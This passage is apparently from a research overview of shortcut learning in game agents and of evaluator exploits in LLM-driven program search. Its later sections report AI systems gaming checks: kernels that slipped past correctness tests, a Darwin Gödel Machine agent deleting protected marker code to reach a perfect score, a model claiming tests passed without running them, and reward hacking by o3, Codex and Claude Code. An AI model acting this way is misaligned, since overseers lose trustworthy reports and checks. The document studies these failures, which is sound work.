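The CoinRun reward also matched the goal on every training level, but the agent learned to run to the right-hand end instead of to the coin. It pursued this cue in place of the goal, whereas the Sonic agent used the timer only to help decide when to move.

Each level ended with a wall as well as a coin, so the agent might have been heading for the wall. Langosco and colleagues tested this by letting the agent pass through the wall. If the wall was its target, it should have stopped there or gone back. All 114 times it reached the wall, it went through and kept moving right.

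The training method uses two learned functions. The *actor* chooses actions, and the *critic* estimates how much reward will follow. The critic gave high values to images from the end of a level, and the coin's visibility made no clear difference. Its estimate peaked just before the agent passed through the wall, but the actor kept moving the agent past it. The two had therefore learned different substitutes for the coin, even though they trained together on the same reward.

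Langosco and colleagues got similar results in mazes. When a piece of cheese was always in the top right corner during training, the agent later went to that corner wherever the cheese was. Varying the cheese's position near the corner during training didn't stop the agent from relying on position until the area was quite large.

In another maze, the agent was trained to reach a yellow diagonal line. The test mazes contained a red diagonal line and a yellow gem instead, and the agent went for the gem 89% of the time. This is a failure only if the designer cared about the shape and not the colour. The training reward was correct either way, since it didn't distinguish between the two.

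In a third maze, the agent earned reward by opening chests, and each chest used up a key. Training mazes had twice as many chests as keys, so it made sense to collect every key. The test mazes had twice as many keys as chests, but the agent still went out of its way to collect spare keys before opening the last chest. The game shows collected keys in the top right corner of the screen, and the agent occasionally spent the rest of the game trying to reach those pictures.

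### The opponent in Pong

In Pong, the computer opponent moves its paddle up and down to stay level with the ball. *Better Decisions through the Right Causal World Model* (2025) explains that an agent can therefore judge the ball's height from the opponent's paddle, but an agent that does this will miss the ball if the opponent starts moving differently.

Li, Zhang and Bareinboim (2025), in *Confounding Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning*, made saliency maps of a Pong agent that won almost every point. The maps highlighted the scoreboard and the opponent's paddle. Li and colleagues argue that a player needs neither, because the opponent plays the same way whatever the score and returning the ball is enough to stay in the game.

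That is convincing for the scoreboard but less so for the opponent's paddle. According to the same paper, the agent wins points by sending the ball where the opponent can't reach it, which is easier if it knows where the opponent is. The paddle therefore helps the agent aim, even though it is an unreliable guide to the ball, and a saliency map can't show which of these the agent uses it for.

Li and colleagues then hid the score and other parts of the screen in 12 Atari games and trained new agents. An ordinary DQN agent learned almost nothing in the first million steps. In Pong it averaged −20.8, about the same as random play, though Li and colleagues report that such agents usually start to improve after about three million steps. Early learning was evidently easier when the hidden areas were visible.

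The paper's own method learned much faster, from the original agent's play with the full screen. When the original agent chose a different action from the one being evaluated, the method assigned the untried action the worst possible result. The new agents did better than the original in 7 of the 12 games, including Pong, where they averaged 21.0 against 20.8.

| Game | Original agent, full screen | New agent, partly hidden screen |
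|---|---|---|
| Pong | 20.8 | 21.0 |
| Gopher | 5,480.6 | 7,327.2 |
| Kung-Fu Master | 35,400 | 44,196 |
| Boxing | 89.0 | 71.5 |
| Breakout | 219.2 | 131.2 |
| Seaquest | 1,412.4 | 980.0 |

Li and colleagues suggest that the original agents may have lost points by relying on misleading features. But the new agents also used a different learning method, and the masks often hid much more than the score, such as the right half of the ring in Boxing. The results show that agents can play many of these games well without a score display, but they don't show that removing it improved play.

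### Displays that an agent needs

Some of the numbers and bars on the screen give information that a player needs. In Seaquest, the oxygen bar shows when the submarine has to surface, so hiding it would make the game harder for a person as well as an agent. *Free-Lunch Saliency via Attention in Atari Agents* (2019) describes an agent that had learned to attend to this bar.

In the Atari game Enduro, the player has to pass a set number of cars each day, and passing more earns nothing until the next day begins. Yang, Bai and colleagues (2018), in *Learn to Interpret Atari Agents*, built a network with two attention maps that mark the parts of the screen it uses most. During normal driving, both maps covered the road. When the agent had passed enough cars, flags appeared on the mileage board, both maps moved to the board, and the agent stopped driving. Shortly before the next day began, one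 map moved to the colours of the dawn sky, and the agent started to accelerate.

The flags reliably signal that there is no more reward that day, and hiding them would not give the agent a reason to drive. If the designer wants the agent to keep driving anyway, the fault is in the score, as it was with the agents that refused to play Tennis.

Attention to a display doesn't always affect an agent's behaviour. When about 13 cars remained, one of the attention maps shifted from the other cars to the countdown, but the researchers noticed no change in how the agent drove.

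A display is therefore a problem only when the agent depends on it and it can stop indicating the right action. The Sonic clock meets both conditions because the pits are in different places in each level, but the oxygen bar doesn't, because an empty bar means the same thing throughout the game.

### Search tools and prompt cues

Language models can learn similar cues from text. In *Spurious Tool Use*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used reinforcement learning to train a 7-billion-parameter model to answer questions. The model could search the web or run Python code. Half of the 1,000 training questions were factual and usually benefited from a search, and the other half were maths problems that usually benefited from code.

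In each experiment, the researchers added an irrelevant piece of text to all the factual questions. The text was a made-up web index label in one experiment, a tag with the word "reference" in another, and an instruction to put the final answer between tags in a third. They then added the same text to maths problems and counted how often the model searched the web.

The web index label had the largest effect. On GSM8K, a set of school-level maths problems, the model searched in 40.1% of cases with the label and 0.9% without it. Accuracy hardly changed, at 83.0% with the label and 84.4% without, so someone who checked only the answers would probably not notice the extra searches. The answer-tag instruction reduced accuracy more. Models trained with it got 81.6% of these problems right when it was present and 93.4% when it wasn't.

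The researchers also varied how reliably the answer-tag instruction appeared with factual questions. The table shows the percentage-point change in searches when they added the instruction to maths problems. The training problems came from DeepMath, the harder set.

| Share of cued training examples that were factual | DeepMath | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | +21.7 | +9.5 |
| 90% | +12.1 | +9.0 |
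| 80% | +11.7 | +8.4 |
| 70% | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| 60% | +1.4 | 0.0 |
| 50% | +2.1 | +0.7 |

The effect is clear at 80% and above and mostly disappears at 70% and below. At 50%, the cue carries no information about the type of question, so the 2.1-point change there is probably noise. The evidence for the sharp drop between 80% and 70% is limited to one cue and one small model, with a single run of only 30 training steps at each level, so the exact threshold may not hold elsewhere.

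In CoinRun, exceptions in 2% of the training levels greatly improved the agent's behaviour, whereas here the model still followed the cue when 20% of cued examples were exceptions. One likely reason is that a CoinRun agent loses the entire reward if it misses the coin, while a model that makes an unnecessary search can still give the right answer and earn full reward.

Cues for running code had almost no effect. Yang and colleagues think this is because the model never got much better at the maths problems. Its accuracy on them stayed between 45% and 50% during training, while its accuracy on factual questions rose from about 45% to 75%. A cue may become linked to a tool only once the model has learned to use that tool well. The wording also seems to matter, because when the researchers added code-related cues to the factual questions instead, searches on maths problems rose by at most 3.5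 points.

Changing the reward helped in this case. The researchers had another language model judge whether each tool call was necessary, and subtracted 0.5 from the reward for each unnecessary one. Searches on maths problems fell to 0.3% or less, with or without the cue. Besides the problem with the cue, the original reward had depended only on the final answer, so needless searches were not penalised.

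It is less clear what the model learned from the new reward. When the cue appeared only on factual questions in training, the penalty could never apply to a maths problem with the cue. The model may have learned to judge when a question needs a search, or just to search less. Either would explain the results on maths problems, where searching was rarely useful.

### Evolved networks and score displays

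There seems to be no documented case of an evolved network that relies on a score display, so the clearest evidence that agents use display cues comes from reinforcement learning.

The closest evolved example is probably *Neuroevolution of Self-Interpretable Agents* (2020), which evolved networks that pick out a few patches of the screen and act on those. The patches are visible, so anyone can check what the network uses. The networks averaged 914 in a car-racing game, where 900 counts as solving it, and 1,125 in a fireball-dodging game, where 750 does. The paper doesn't report any network relying on a score or timer.

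Nothing obvious stops evolved policies from relying on cues such as the score display, because evolution also selects only by score. Evolved policies have used other unintended signals, such as the average value of one colour layer in Kung-Fu Master. Researchers may not have checked whether they also use score displays, since saliency maps have mostly been applied to networks trained by reinforcement learning.

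## How to test what an agent is responding to

Watching an agent play may not reveal that it relies on a cue. A saliency map can suggest possible cues, but changing the game and seeing whether the agent's play changes gives much stronger evidence that the agent depends on one.

### Agents that played from hints

*Visualizing and Understanding Atari Agents* describes an experiment in which researchers planted a cue. They encoded a strong Atari agent's most likely next action in a few "hint pixels" at the top of each frame, then trained new networks to predict what that agent would do. A control group of networks saw random hint pixels, so they had to use the game itself.

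After three million frames of training, all the networks scored at or above human level. The researchers couldn't tell the two groups apart by watching them play. But the saliency maps differed clearly in all three games they tried, because those of the networks with real hints highlighted the hint pixels.

The researchers also showed 31 students videos of two Breakout agents, a control agent and one that used hints, and asked which had the more robust strategy. At first, 11 chose the control agent and 15 chose the hint agent. After the students saw the same videos with saliency maps, 18 chose the control agent and 8 chose the hint agent. About two-thirds had initially thought that the hint agent mainly used the ball, but after seeing the maps about two-thirds said that it mainly used the hint pixels.

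The maps evidently helped, although 13 of the 31 students still didn't pick the control agent. Every student saw the plain videos first, so a second viewing may also have changed some answers.

This was also an easy case for a saliency map. The networks learned by imitating an expert, not from reward, and the hint pixels contained the exact answer they had to predict. A timer or a score display is a much weaker cue. The researchers also knew where to look, which they usually wouldn't with an ordinarily trained agent.

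### What a saliency map measures

The maps in *Visualizing and Understanding Atari Agents* come from blurring one small part of the screen at a time. If I is the current frame and A is a blurred copy of it, the altered frame is

I′ = I · (1 − M) + A · M

M is a mask with a value between 0 and 1 for each pixel. The value is close to 1 at the chosen point and fades towards 0 over the surrounding pixels, so only that area becomes blurred. A blur removes detail without adding edges that the network might react to, as a grey square would.

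The network then processes both frames. Let u_a be its preference for action a with the original frame, before it turns its preferences into probabilities, and u′_a its preference with the altered frame. The saliency of the chosen point is

S = ½ · Σ (u_a − u′_a)², summed over all actions a

The researchers repeated this at every fifth pixel in each direction, which gives 256 points on an 80-by-80-pixel frame. For the critic, they used half the squared change in its estimate.

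S therefore measures how much the network's preferences change when it loses detail in one place. It doesn't indicate which action gains or loses, or whether the agent's behaviour changes. An invented example with three actions shows why.

| Frame | Left | Stay | Right | Saliency S | Probability of moving left |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 2.0 | 1.0 | 0.5 | – | 63% |
| Ball blurred | 1.0 | 2.0 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 23% |
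| Score blurred | 3.0 | 2.0 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 63% |

Blurring the ball changes the agent's most likely move from left to staying still. Blurring the score raises all three preferences by the same amount, so the probabilities don't change. Yet the score gets a higher saliency than the ball. The researchers could have avoided this by comparing probabilities, but they found that comparing preferences gave sharper maps.

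The method also blurs only the latest frame, and these agents had a memory of earlier ones. One agent beat the computer opponent in Pong more than 95% of the time. As the ball approached, the map highlighted little except the agent's own paddle. The researchers concluded that the agent was exploiting the game's predictability and had overfitted to its opponent. But the map is also consistent with an agent that had properly tracked the ball over several frames and so needed little from the latest one.

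Other methods also have limits. Gradient saliency calculates how a tiny change in each pixel would affect the output, but such changes may be impossible in the game. Object saliency covers a whole object with the background colour. Some researchers instead build an attention layer into the network and map what it emphasises. *Free-Lunch Saliency via Attention in Atari Agents* compares these maps with recordings of people's eye movements. A close match means that the agent emphasises the same places as people do, but it may use what is there differently.

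### From a bright patch to an explanation

*Exploratory Not Explanatory* examines how researchers have used saliency maps to explain agents trained by reinforcement learning. Its survey found 46 claims in 11 papers. Forty proposed a reason for the agent's behaviour, but only three came with more direct experimental evidence.

In one of those three cases, the maps suggested that a Ms. Pac-Man agent had memorised positions. The researchers put an extra pellet right next to its usual route, and the agent went past without eating it. In another, they turned a formation of Space Invaders upside down. The agent kept shooting from the left as before and failed to clear the formation.

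Several of the other 43 claims appeared earlier, including the suggestion that a Seaquest agent mistook divers for enemies. The survey calls this claim unfalsifiable because it is unclear what experiment could show that a network had "misunderstood" a diver.

The paper recommends stating which objects are salient, what the agent has supposedly learned about them, and how it should behave as a result. Researchers can then change the game and check whether the agent behaves as predicted. The paper uses ToyBox for these tests, a set of rewritten Atari games in which researchers can set the position of every object.

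In one Breakout frame, the saliency map was bright around a tunnel through the bricks. The saliency weakened when the researchers moved the bricks to the left and strengthened when they moved them to the right, so the brightness depended partly on where the tunnel was. If the agent had learned to aim at tunnels, a skill that researchers often attribute to Breakout agents, the tunnel should have stayed bright in both positions.

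In Amidar, a maze game, enemies seemed to become more salient as they approached the player. For one of the five enemies, distance and saliency had a correlation of −0.275 over 1,000 frames of ordinary play. When the researchers moved that enemy nearer or farther away, the correlation was only −0.028. Something else that varied during play probably explains most of the original correlation.

### Changing the score in Amidar

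The player in Amidar has to cover every passage of the maze while avoiding enemies. The saliency maps often highlighted the displayed score as strongly as the player's character. The agent may have used the score to keep its place on a memorised route. The game is deterministic, so if the agent always takes the same route, a given score always appears at the same point along it.

The researchers changed the displayed score in four ways and averaged the results over 50 runs of up to 1,000 steps. All four changes affected the agent's reward, usually because the agent died early. The agent clearly played worse when the score jumped, either by resetting to zero or by taking random values. However, the saliency of the score followed much the same pattern as in the unaltered game.

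The table shows the correlation between the change in reward and the change in saliency for each intervention and each type of map.

| Displayed score | Object saliency | Blur saliency | Gradient saliency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reset to 0 every 5 to 20 steps | 0.274 | −0.10 | 0.149 |
| Random value from 1 to 200 every 5 to 20 steps | 0.142 | −0.02 | 0.281 |
| Fixed at a value from 0 to 200 | 0.041 | −0.02 | 0.286 |
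| Starts at 3,000 and falls by 1 to 20 each step | 0.119 | −0.09 | 0.261 |

Even the strongest correlation, 0.286, accounts for only about 8% of the variation. A researcher with only the maps could not have worked out which changes would do the most damage.

An agent can behave differently even when its saliency maps are similar, because saliency measures the size of an effect and not its direction. Suppose the agent turns left when the score display reads 50 and right when it reads 120. Blurring the score could change the network's preferences by the same amount in both cases, so the maps would look alike. But if the display reads 120 when the agent should turn left, it turns right and may run into an enemy.

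The experiment is good evidence that the score display affected this agent's play. It is weaker evidence that the agent used the score to follow its route, because an unfamiliar display might disrupt a network for other reasons. A score of 3,000 at the start of a game and a score that suddenly drops to zero are both unlike anything in training. A better test would show the agent a score from an earlier point on its route and check whether it made the move it usually makes at that point.

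Saliency can predict behaviour in a simpler setting. Beylier, Hofmann and Scherf (2024), in *Revealing the Learning Process in Reinforcement Learning Agents Through Attention-Oriented Metrics*, trained 50 agents on each of three versions of Pong. One had only the usual ball, one added a second ball worth no points, and one also gave the agent a point for hitting the second ball and took one away for missing it. They measured how strongly each network's output depended on each object, averaged over 150 frames.

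They then sent both balls towards the agent at once, too far apart for it to hit both, and repeated this along 100 different paths. The more an agent's output had depended on one ball rather than the other, the more it tended to hit that ball. Agents trained with the worthless ball still responded to it in both the saliency measure and the test. Here the measure was used only to predict a choice between two balls, which is much easier than explaining a whole strategy, and a separate experiment checked the prediction.

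### The opponent's paddle in Pong

In *Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Delfosse, Sztwiertnia and colleagues (2024) found an unintended cue in ordinary Pong by building agents whose decisions people can read. Their agents, called SCoBots, receive a list of the objects on the screen and the relations between them, such as distance and speed. A decision tree, a series of yes-or-no questions, turns this information into an action.

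The tree for Pong chose its moves mainly from the vertical distance between the two paddles and largely ignored the ball. This works because the opponent's paddle follows the ball closely. The researchers recorded the heights of the ball and the opponent's paddle every ten frames while a random agent played for 100,000 frames, and found a correlation of 0.996. The ball also flickers on the screen, which may make the paddle the more reliable guide.

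They then made the opponent invisible while it kept playing as usual. Both the SCoBots and ordinary deep networks trained on pixels fell to about the level of random play. Saliency maps of the deep networks had highlighted the ball and both paddles, so the networks had seemed to be responding to sensible features of the game.

Removing the paddle also gives the network a screen unlike those it was trained on, which might explain part of the drop. A fairer test keeps the opponent visible but makes it stand still after it returns the ball, so its paddle no longer shows where the ball is going. In a later study by some of the same researchers, a DQN agent that had averaged 19 fell to −15 in this version. The best possible score is 21, and random play gets about −20.6. The unfamiliar screen therefore can't be the whole explanation.

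Delfosse and colleagues also retrained SCoBots without the opponent in their list of objects. These agents averaged 17.5 in ordinary Pong, against 17.2 for the earlier agents, and they could also play when the opponent was invisible. They could win without knowing where the opponent was, by hitting steep shots that it struggles to reach. The retrained agents also lacked some other inputs, such as colours, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of removing the opponent, but it shows that an agent can score well in Pong without this cue.

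### Simpler versions of familiar games

In the later study, *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence*, Delfosse, Blüml and colleagues (2025) tested six kinds of deep reinforcement learning agent on altered versions of 17 Atari games, without further training. They altered each game by overwriting values in its memory while it ran. They mostly chose changes that should make a game easier or leave its difficulty about the same, because a lower score in a harder game might only reflect the extra difficulty.

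To check that the altered games were no harder than the originals, the researchers recruited people online to play 15 of the games and one altered version of each. Each person practised the original game for 10 to 15 minutes, played it for another 15, and then played the altered version for 15. The paper gives the number of participants as 128, 134 and 160 in different places.

The study measures the change in performance relative to random play:

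change = [(M_new − R_new) − (M_old − R_old)] / |M_old − R_old|

M is the average score of the agent or person, and R is the score of random play. In Pong, where the opponent stands still after returning the ball, the DQN agent's score fell from 39.6 points above random play to 5.6 above it, a change of (5.6 − 39.6) / 39.6 = −86%. A change of −100% means the agent does no better than random play.

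People improved in 13 of the 15 games. The agents did much worse in most of them. Even IMPALA, the most robust of the deep agents, lost more than half its performance in 10 games. The table shows some of the scores. PPO is a widely used policy-gradient method, and IMPALA is a reinforcement learning method that here uses a larger network.

| Game and change | DQN | PPO | IMPALA | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|
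| Freeway: all cars stop | 27 → 0 | 31 → 8 | 33 → 35 | 18 → 36 |
| Pong: opponent stands still after its shot | 19 → −15 | 18 → −15 | 9 → 6 | −15 → −12 |
| Space Invaders: shields move 3 pixels | 4,173 → 475 | 1,406 → 1,158 | 11,514 → 8,252 | 238 → 287 |
| Breakout: ball and paddle turn red | 123 → 4 | 391 → 4 | 303 → 76 | 8 → 10 |
| Seaquest: no enemies | 5,916 → 268 | 1,836 → 0 | 951 → 0 | 2,626 → 12,192 |
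| Kangaroo: no enemies or coconuts | 9,669 → 19 | 13,525 → 0 | 6,244 → 0 | 460 → 2,431 |

Freeway is probably the most striking case. Crossing the road is trivial when the cars stop, yet the DQN agent never got across. It may have learned to move in response to passing cars, although the scores alone can't confirm this. IMPALA crossed as often as it did when the cars were moving, so reinforcement learning doesn't always produce this failure.

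In Space Invaders, moving the shields by one pixel cut the DQN agent's score from 4,173 to 1,314. People would often not notice the shift.

Delfosse and colleagues conclude that deep reinforcement learning agents consistently rely on shortcuts. The score drops are strong evidence that the agents are fragile, but they don't all have the same cause. In Kangaroo, the player is supposed to climb to the top to rescue a baby kangaroo, but punching monkeys earns more points. An agent that has learned to punch monkeys has nothing to do when they are gone. It fails because the game's points don't match the intended goal, not because it relied on a misleading cue. Seaquest without enemies is similar, because an agent that never learned to rescue divers can't earn many points there.

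Changing the colours in Breakout cut an ordinary PPO agent's score from 391 to 4. PPO agents that saw masks marking the positions of objects, but not their colours, scored 259 in the original game and 256 in the recoloured one, so the ordinary agent seems to have failed because it no longer recognised the ball or paddle. Better object recognition isn't always enough. In Pong, the score of an agent that received a list of object positions fell from 19 to −20 when the opponent stood still.

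The comparison with people also needs care. Everyone played the original game first, so they had practised for about half an hour before they reached the altered version. Their absolute scores were often low. In Pong, people averaged −15 in the original game, about what the DQN agent scored after its collapse. The results show that people cope with these changes better than the agents do, but not that they play better.

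### A procedure for finding cues

These experiments suggest the following way to test an agent.

1. List the candidate cues, such as a counter, a clock, an opponent, a background or an object that is always in the same place. A saliency map can suggest candidates, but the list should also include plausible ones that the map leaves dark. For each one, write down what the agent should do differently if it relies on that cue.

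2. Remove or scramble each cue while leaving the rest of the game alone. Hiding a display removes its information but may also create an unfamiliar picture. Scrambling it, for example by showing a score from another point in the game, keeps the picture familiar and breaks only the link with the right action. It also helps to make an equally large change to something irrelevant. If that hurts the agent just as much, the agent may simply be sensitive to any change.

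3. Let the agent play many games with and without each change, and compare the scores. Record what the agent does as well, because a cue can alter behaviour without affecting the score. The language model that searched the web when it saw an irrelevant label still answered almost as many questions correctly.

4. Retrain the agent without the cue, and test it both in the ordinary game and under new conditions.

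Changing one cue at a time can miss that an agent relies on it if another cue carries the same information. An agent playing Sonic could use either the timer or the scrolling background to tell how far it had got, so hiding only one might have little effect. Related cues therefore need testing together as well as separately.

If changing a cue lowers an agent's score, but an agent retrained without the cue plays as well as the original did, then the original relied on something the task doesn't require. The opponent's paddle in Pong seems to be such a cue. If the retrained agent plays worse, the task may require the information, as Seaquest probably requires the oxygen bar. But the cue may only have made learning faster, which seems possible for the DQN agents that trained on partly hidden screens. Longer training would help to distinguish these two possibilities.

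## Evolving programs with language models

Classic genetic programming mutates programs at random. In a newer form, a language model does the mutation by reading a program and writing a changed version. The population, scoring and selection stay the same.

An early system of this kind, Evolution through Large Models, used models trained on code as mutation operators (*Hyper Algorithm Design Agent*, 2026). Joel Lehman led that work as well as the collection of surprises described earlier. In 2023, Google DeepMind's FunSearch evolved programs that construct cap sets, which are sets of points with no three in a line, and found larger ones than any previously known. *Measuring Progress in Reasoning Toward Mathematical Discovery with Automatic Verification* (2026) counts this among the first results on open problems to come from a language model. Novikov, Vũ and colleagues (2025) presented FunSearch's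 successor in *AlphaEvolve*.

### How AlphaEvolve works

The user supplies a description of the problem, a simple starting program and an *evaluator*, a separate program that runs each candidate and gives it a score. Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues (2025), in *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale*, describe the loop that follows:

1. The system picks some of the better-scoring programs from its store.
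2. It puts them into a prompt, along with the problem description and any advice from the user.
3. A language model writes a modified program.
4. The evaluator runs the new program and returns a score.
5. High-scoring programs go into the store, and the loop starts again.

The store can use MAP-Elites, according to *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026). MAP-Elites, which kept the best gait of each type for the six-legged robot, stops the store from filling up with near-copies of one program.

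*Evolving Local Corrections for Global Constructions in Combinatorics* (2026) gives a small example of an evaluator. A program outputs the centres of some circles, and the evaluator rejects malformed answers, calculates the radius and returns it as the score. Suppose two equal circles have to fit inside a unit square. The largest possible radius is the smaller of half the distance between the centres and the shortest distance from a centre to a side. Centres at (0.25, 0.5) and (0.75, 0.5) give a radius of 0.25. If the model changes the program so that the centres move towards opposite corners, to (0.3, 0.3) and (0.7, 0.7), the radius rises to 0.283 and the new program goes into the store.

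The evaluator is the only part of the loop that checks the geometry. If it left out the distance to the sides, a program that placed two centres a kilometre apart would get an enormous score, and the system would keep that program.

### What a model changes

Suppose an improvement takes three changes to a program, each with a 1 in 100 chance of appearing by random mutation. All three appear together about once in a million offspring. If none helps alone, selection can't build them up one at a time. A language model may write all three in a single edit, because it was trained on a lot of code with the same structure. The same reasoning applies to an exploit that takes several steps.

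Each call to a model takes far more computation than a random change, so the method is worthwhile only if it needs far fewer candidates. Georgiev and colleagues say it can often need thousands or even millions of times fewer than a standard local search. They also suggest that searching programs favours simple, regular solutions, since many elegant mathematical objects can be described in short programs. Better models have reduced the number of candidates further. FunSearch used millions of samples from small models to evolve functions of up to 20 lines, whereas AlphaEvolve can evolve hundreds of lines with thousands of samples.

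A model can also use advice, which random mutation can't. Georgiev and colleagues used AlphaEvolve to look for small Nikodym sets. A Nikodym set is a collection of points in a finite grid such that every point of the grid lies on a line whose other points all belong to the collection. On a grid of q² points, where q is the square of a prime, AlphaEvolve at first found sets that left out only about q log q points. The researchers then told it that a set could leave out about q^(3/2) points, without saying how. It immediately found sets that left out a fixed fraction of that number, and eventually it matched the full number.

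Some randomness still seems to help. Runs that used only expensive models sometimes did worse than runs that occasionally called a cheap one, perhaps because weaker models make more varied suggestions.

### Loose verifiers in mathematics

Georgiev and colleagues applied AlphaEvolve to 67 problems. It rediscovered the best known solution to most of them and improved on several. They also report a "cheating phenomenon", in which the system found loopholes in the problem setup instead of genuine solutions. Some loopholes arose because a verifier checked a condition at a limited number of points when it had to hold at infinitely many, and others because cheap language models gave unreliable answers.

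A verifier that checks only some inputs can accept a wrong answer. In an invented example, a problem asks for a function that is never negative between 0 and 1, and the verifier checks it at 0, 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 1. The function −sin²(10πx) passes because it is zero at all eleven points, but it is negative everywhere else. Checking every hundredth would catch this function but miss −sin²(100πx). An exact check is better than a finer one. If the program must return a function made of straight lines between listed points, checking those points is enough, because a straight line between two non-negative values never goes below zero.

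AlphaEvolve's usual method makes leaks in such a verifier more likely to be found. For most of these problems, the evolved program was itself a search method, with a fixed time (100 seconds, say) to improve on the best construction so far. A single call to the language model could therefore lead to a search through millions of candidates, which could find a leak by brute force even if no language model would have found it directly.

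Georgiev and colleagues recommend designing the evaluator carefully, including choosing scores that don't draw the search towards trivial solutions. They also checked results outside the search loop. When AlphaEvolve found a promising construction for a related problem, on Kakeya sets, they asked another AI system, Deep Think, to derive a formula for its size and compared the formula with the actual sizes for several primes. In one case a third system, AlphaProof, turned the argument into a formal proof that a computer could verify. In four and five dimensions the proofs were too hard to formalize this way, so the researchers checked them by hand. A construction that only exploited a leak in the evaluator would be unlikely to pass any of these checks, but few engineering tasks allow a proof.

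Estimates of how much work it takes to build an evaluator differ widely. Georgiev and colleagues say that preparing a problem usually took up to a few hours. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), a study of experts who used AlphaEvolve, describes many months of work to discover hidden constraints and the rewards that led to valid solutions. The problems and users differed, and building a first working evaluator also takes much less work than building one whose score can be trusted.

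### The CUDA Engineer's speed-ups

Sakana AI, a Tokyo company, used the same kind of loop to speed up kernels, which are programs for graphics chips. Each kernel carries out one operation of a neural network, such as multiplying two matrices. The system had to write kernels that gave the same results as PyTorch, a standard software library, in less time. The score was the speed-up, PyTorch's running time divided by the new kernel's, and a kernel counted only if its output was correct.

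On 20 February 2025, *The AI CUDA Engineer* (Lange, Prasad and colleagues, 2025) reported that its system had matched or beaten PyTorch on 186 of 250 tasks and had run a few operations at least 50 times faster. Publicity for the system cited speed-ups as high as 10 to 100 times.

Within days, outsiders found that some of the kernels were bogus. The newsletter Import AI (2025) reports that a Twitter user found a flaw in how the evaluation code handled memory, which let some kernels avoid the correctness check. *Sakana AI Claims Its "AI CUDA Engineer" Can Deliver 10-100× Performance Gains* (2025) quotes a statement in which Sakana confirmed this and said that evolution combined with language models could find ways to trick its verification.

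The loop would have spread such an exploit. Each prompt included up to five earlier kernels that had passed the correctness check, sorted from slowest to fastest so that the model could infer what made a kernel fast. A fake kernel with a huge speed-up would have come last, as the best example.

Lange, Sun and colleagues published a revised paper in September 2025, *Towards Robust Agentic CUDA Kernel Benchmarking, Verification, and Optimization*. They ran an updated system on 200 of the tasks and then removed those they considered contaminated.

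| Result | Speed-up over PyTorch |
|---|---|
| February: median of the 186 successful tasks | 1.52 |
| February: median of all 250 tasks | 1.34 |
| February: a few operations | 50 or more |
| September: average of 200 tasks | 3.13 |
| September: average without contaminated tasks | 1.49 |

The September averages are not corrections of the February medians, because the set of tasks and the language models had changed, and a few extreme values affect an average far more than a median. If 10 of 200 kernels had a false 50-fold speed-up and the other 190 ran at the same speed as PyTorch, the average would be 3.45 and the median 1. So the median of 1.52 may have been roughly right even though some of the largest reported speed-ups were false.

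Lange and colleagues found that their evolutionary system's speed-ups on the full 200 tasks came largely from loopholes. These exploits also distorted a comparison in which the system seemed to do much better than Kevin-32B, a model that another group had trained by reinforcement learning to write kernels.

Many of these loopholes were in KernelBench, the public set of tasks that Sakana used, rather than in Sakana's own code. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, had judged about 40 of the 250 tasks to be flawed. In some, the correct outputs were so small that rounding errors could exceed them. If every correct output is about 0.000001 and the check tolerates errors of 0.00001, a kernel that always returns zero will pass. *KernelBench v0.1*, an update by the benchmark's makers at the Scaling Intelligence Lab, lists other exploits, such as kernels that do nothing and get credit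 for a result already in memory.

Sakana's new evaluator tests each kernel with several kinds of input and starting values, and measures its speed in more than one way. Before the tests, language models screen the proposed kernels for errors in compilation, memory access and arithmetic, and only the most promising half are tested on the graphics chip. The screening models were right 82%, 80% and 73% of the time on small sets of kernels, half of them faulty. This accuracy is high enough to save time on the chip but far too low to replace the tests. On the new tasks, the largest speed-up for a network's forward pass was about 2.5 times.

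### An agent that removed its own markers

The Darwin Gödel Machine (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) evolves coding agents, each made up of a language model and the code that gives it tools and instructions. The model stays unchanged, but each agent can rewrite its own code. The system picks a parent from an archive, favouring agents that score well and have few offspring. The parent reads the logs of its own test results, proposes a new feature and adds it to a copy of itself. The copy joins the archive if it runs and can still edit code.

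After 80 rounds, the best agent solved 50% of the tasks on SWE-bench, a set of real software problems, up from 20% at the start. The same agent scored 28.9% on a benchmark that the search had not used, compared with 14.2% for the original agent, so the search had evidently found real improvements rather than just ways to exploit SWE-bench.

In a separate experiment, Zhang and colleagues asked the system to fix a fault in which the language model, when given very long input, sometimes wrote out a tool call and its result as plain text without running the tool. One log contained a report that six tests had passed, although the model had run none.

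To detect this, the agent's code inserted special markers whenever a tool really ran. If the markers appeared in the model's own text, the model had imitated a tool call. An agent could score up to 1 point for avoiding such imitations and up to 1 more for using real tools throughout, so a perfect score was 2.

One agent reached 1.67 after several genuine attempts at the problem. Another reached 2 after only two modifications, by removing the code that recorded the markers, which its instructions had told it not to change. The fault remained, but without the markers the check could no longer detect an imitation.

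Zhang and colleagues had hidden the checking code from the agents and report that exploits were more frequent when it was visible. Hiding the code was not enough here because the check relied on evidence the agent produced. The evolved program that deleted its target files had similar control over its own test.

It is unclear whether the model was trying to get round the check. Comments in the edited code describe the change as a switch to a more structured format, which is an ordinary change for a programmer to make. The edit could have been a tidy-up that happened to disable the check, and selection would have kept it whether or not the model intended that effect.

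### Coding models trained by reinforcement learning

AlphaEvolve and the Darwin Gödel Machine change the stored programs but not the language model. Reinforcement learning changes the model itself, making it more likely to write code that passes the evaluator's tests. An exploit in AlphaEvolve's store affects only that store's problem, but an exploit rewarded during training can become a habit that the model carries over to other tasks, as the small model trained on irrelevant cues did with its web searches when given maths problems.

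Several groups have tested finished models for reward hacking. In June 2025 METR reported that OpenAI's o3, a reasoning model trained with reinforcement learning, hacked the reward in 30.4% of its runs on RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks. That figure appears in *Hardening Agent Benchmarks with Adversarial Hacker-Fixer Loops* (2026). *EvilGenie* (2025) tested three commercial coding agents and observed explicit reward hacking by OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code. These tests show that the models exploit evaluators but can't show which part of the training is responsible.

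Asking a model to avoid unintended strategies may not help. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026), from MIRI, a research institute concerned with AI risk, reports that the rate of reward hacking was 80% with the original prompt and 95% with an added request to use only methods that the task's designer likely intended. The increase could be chance if there were few runs, but the request clearly didn't stop the behaviour.

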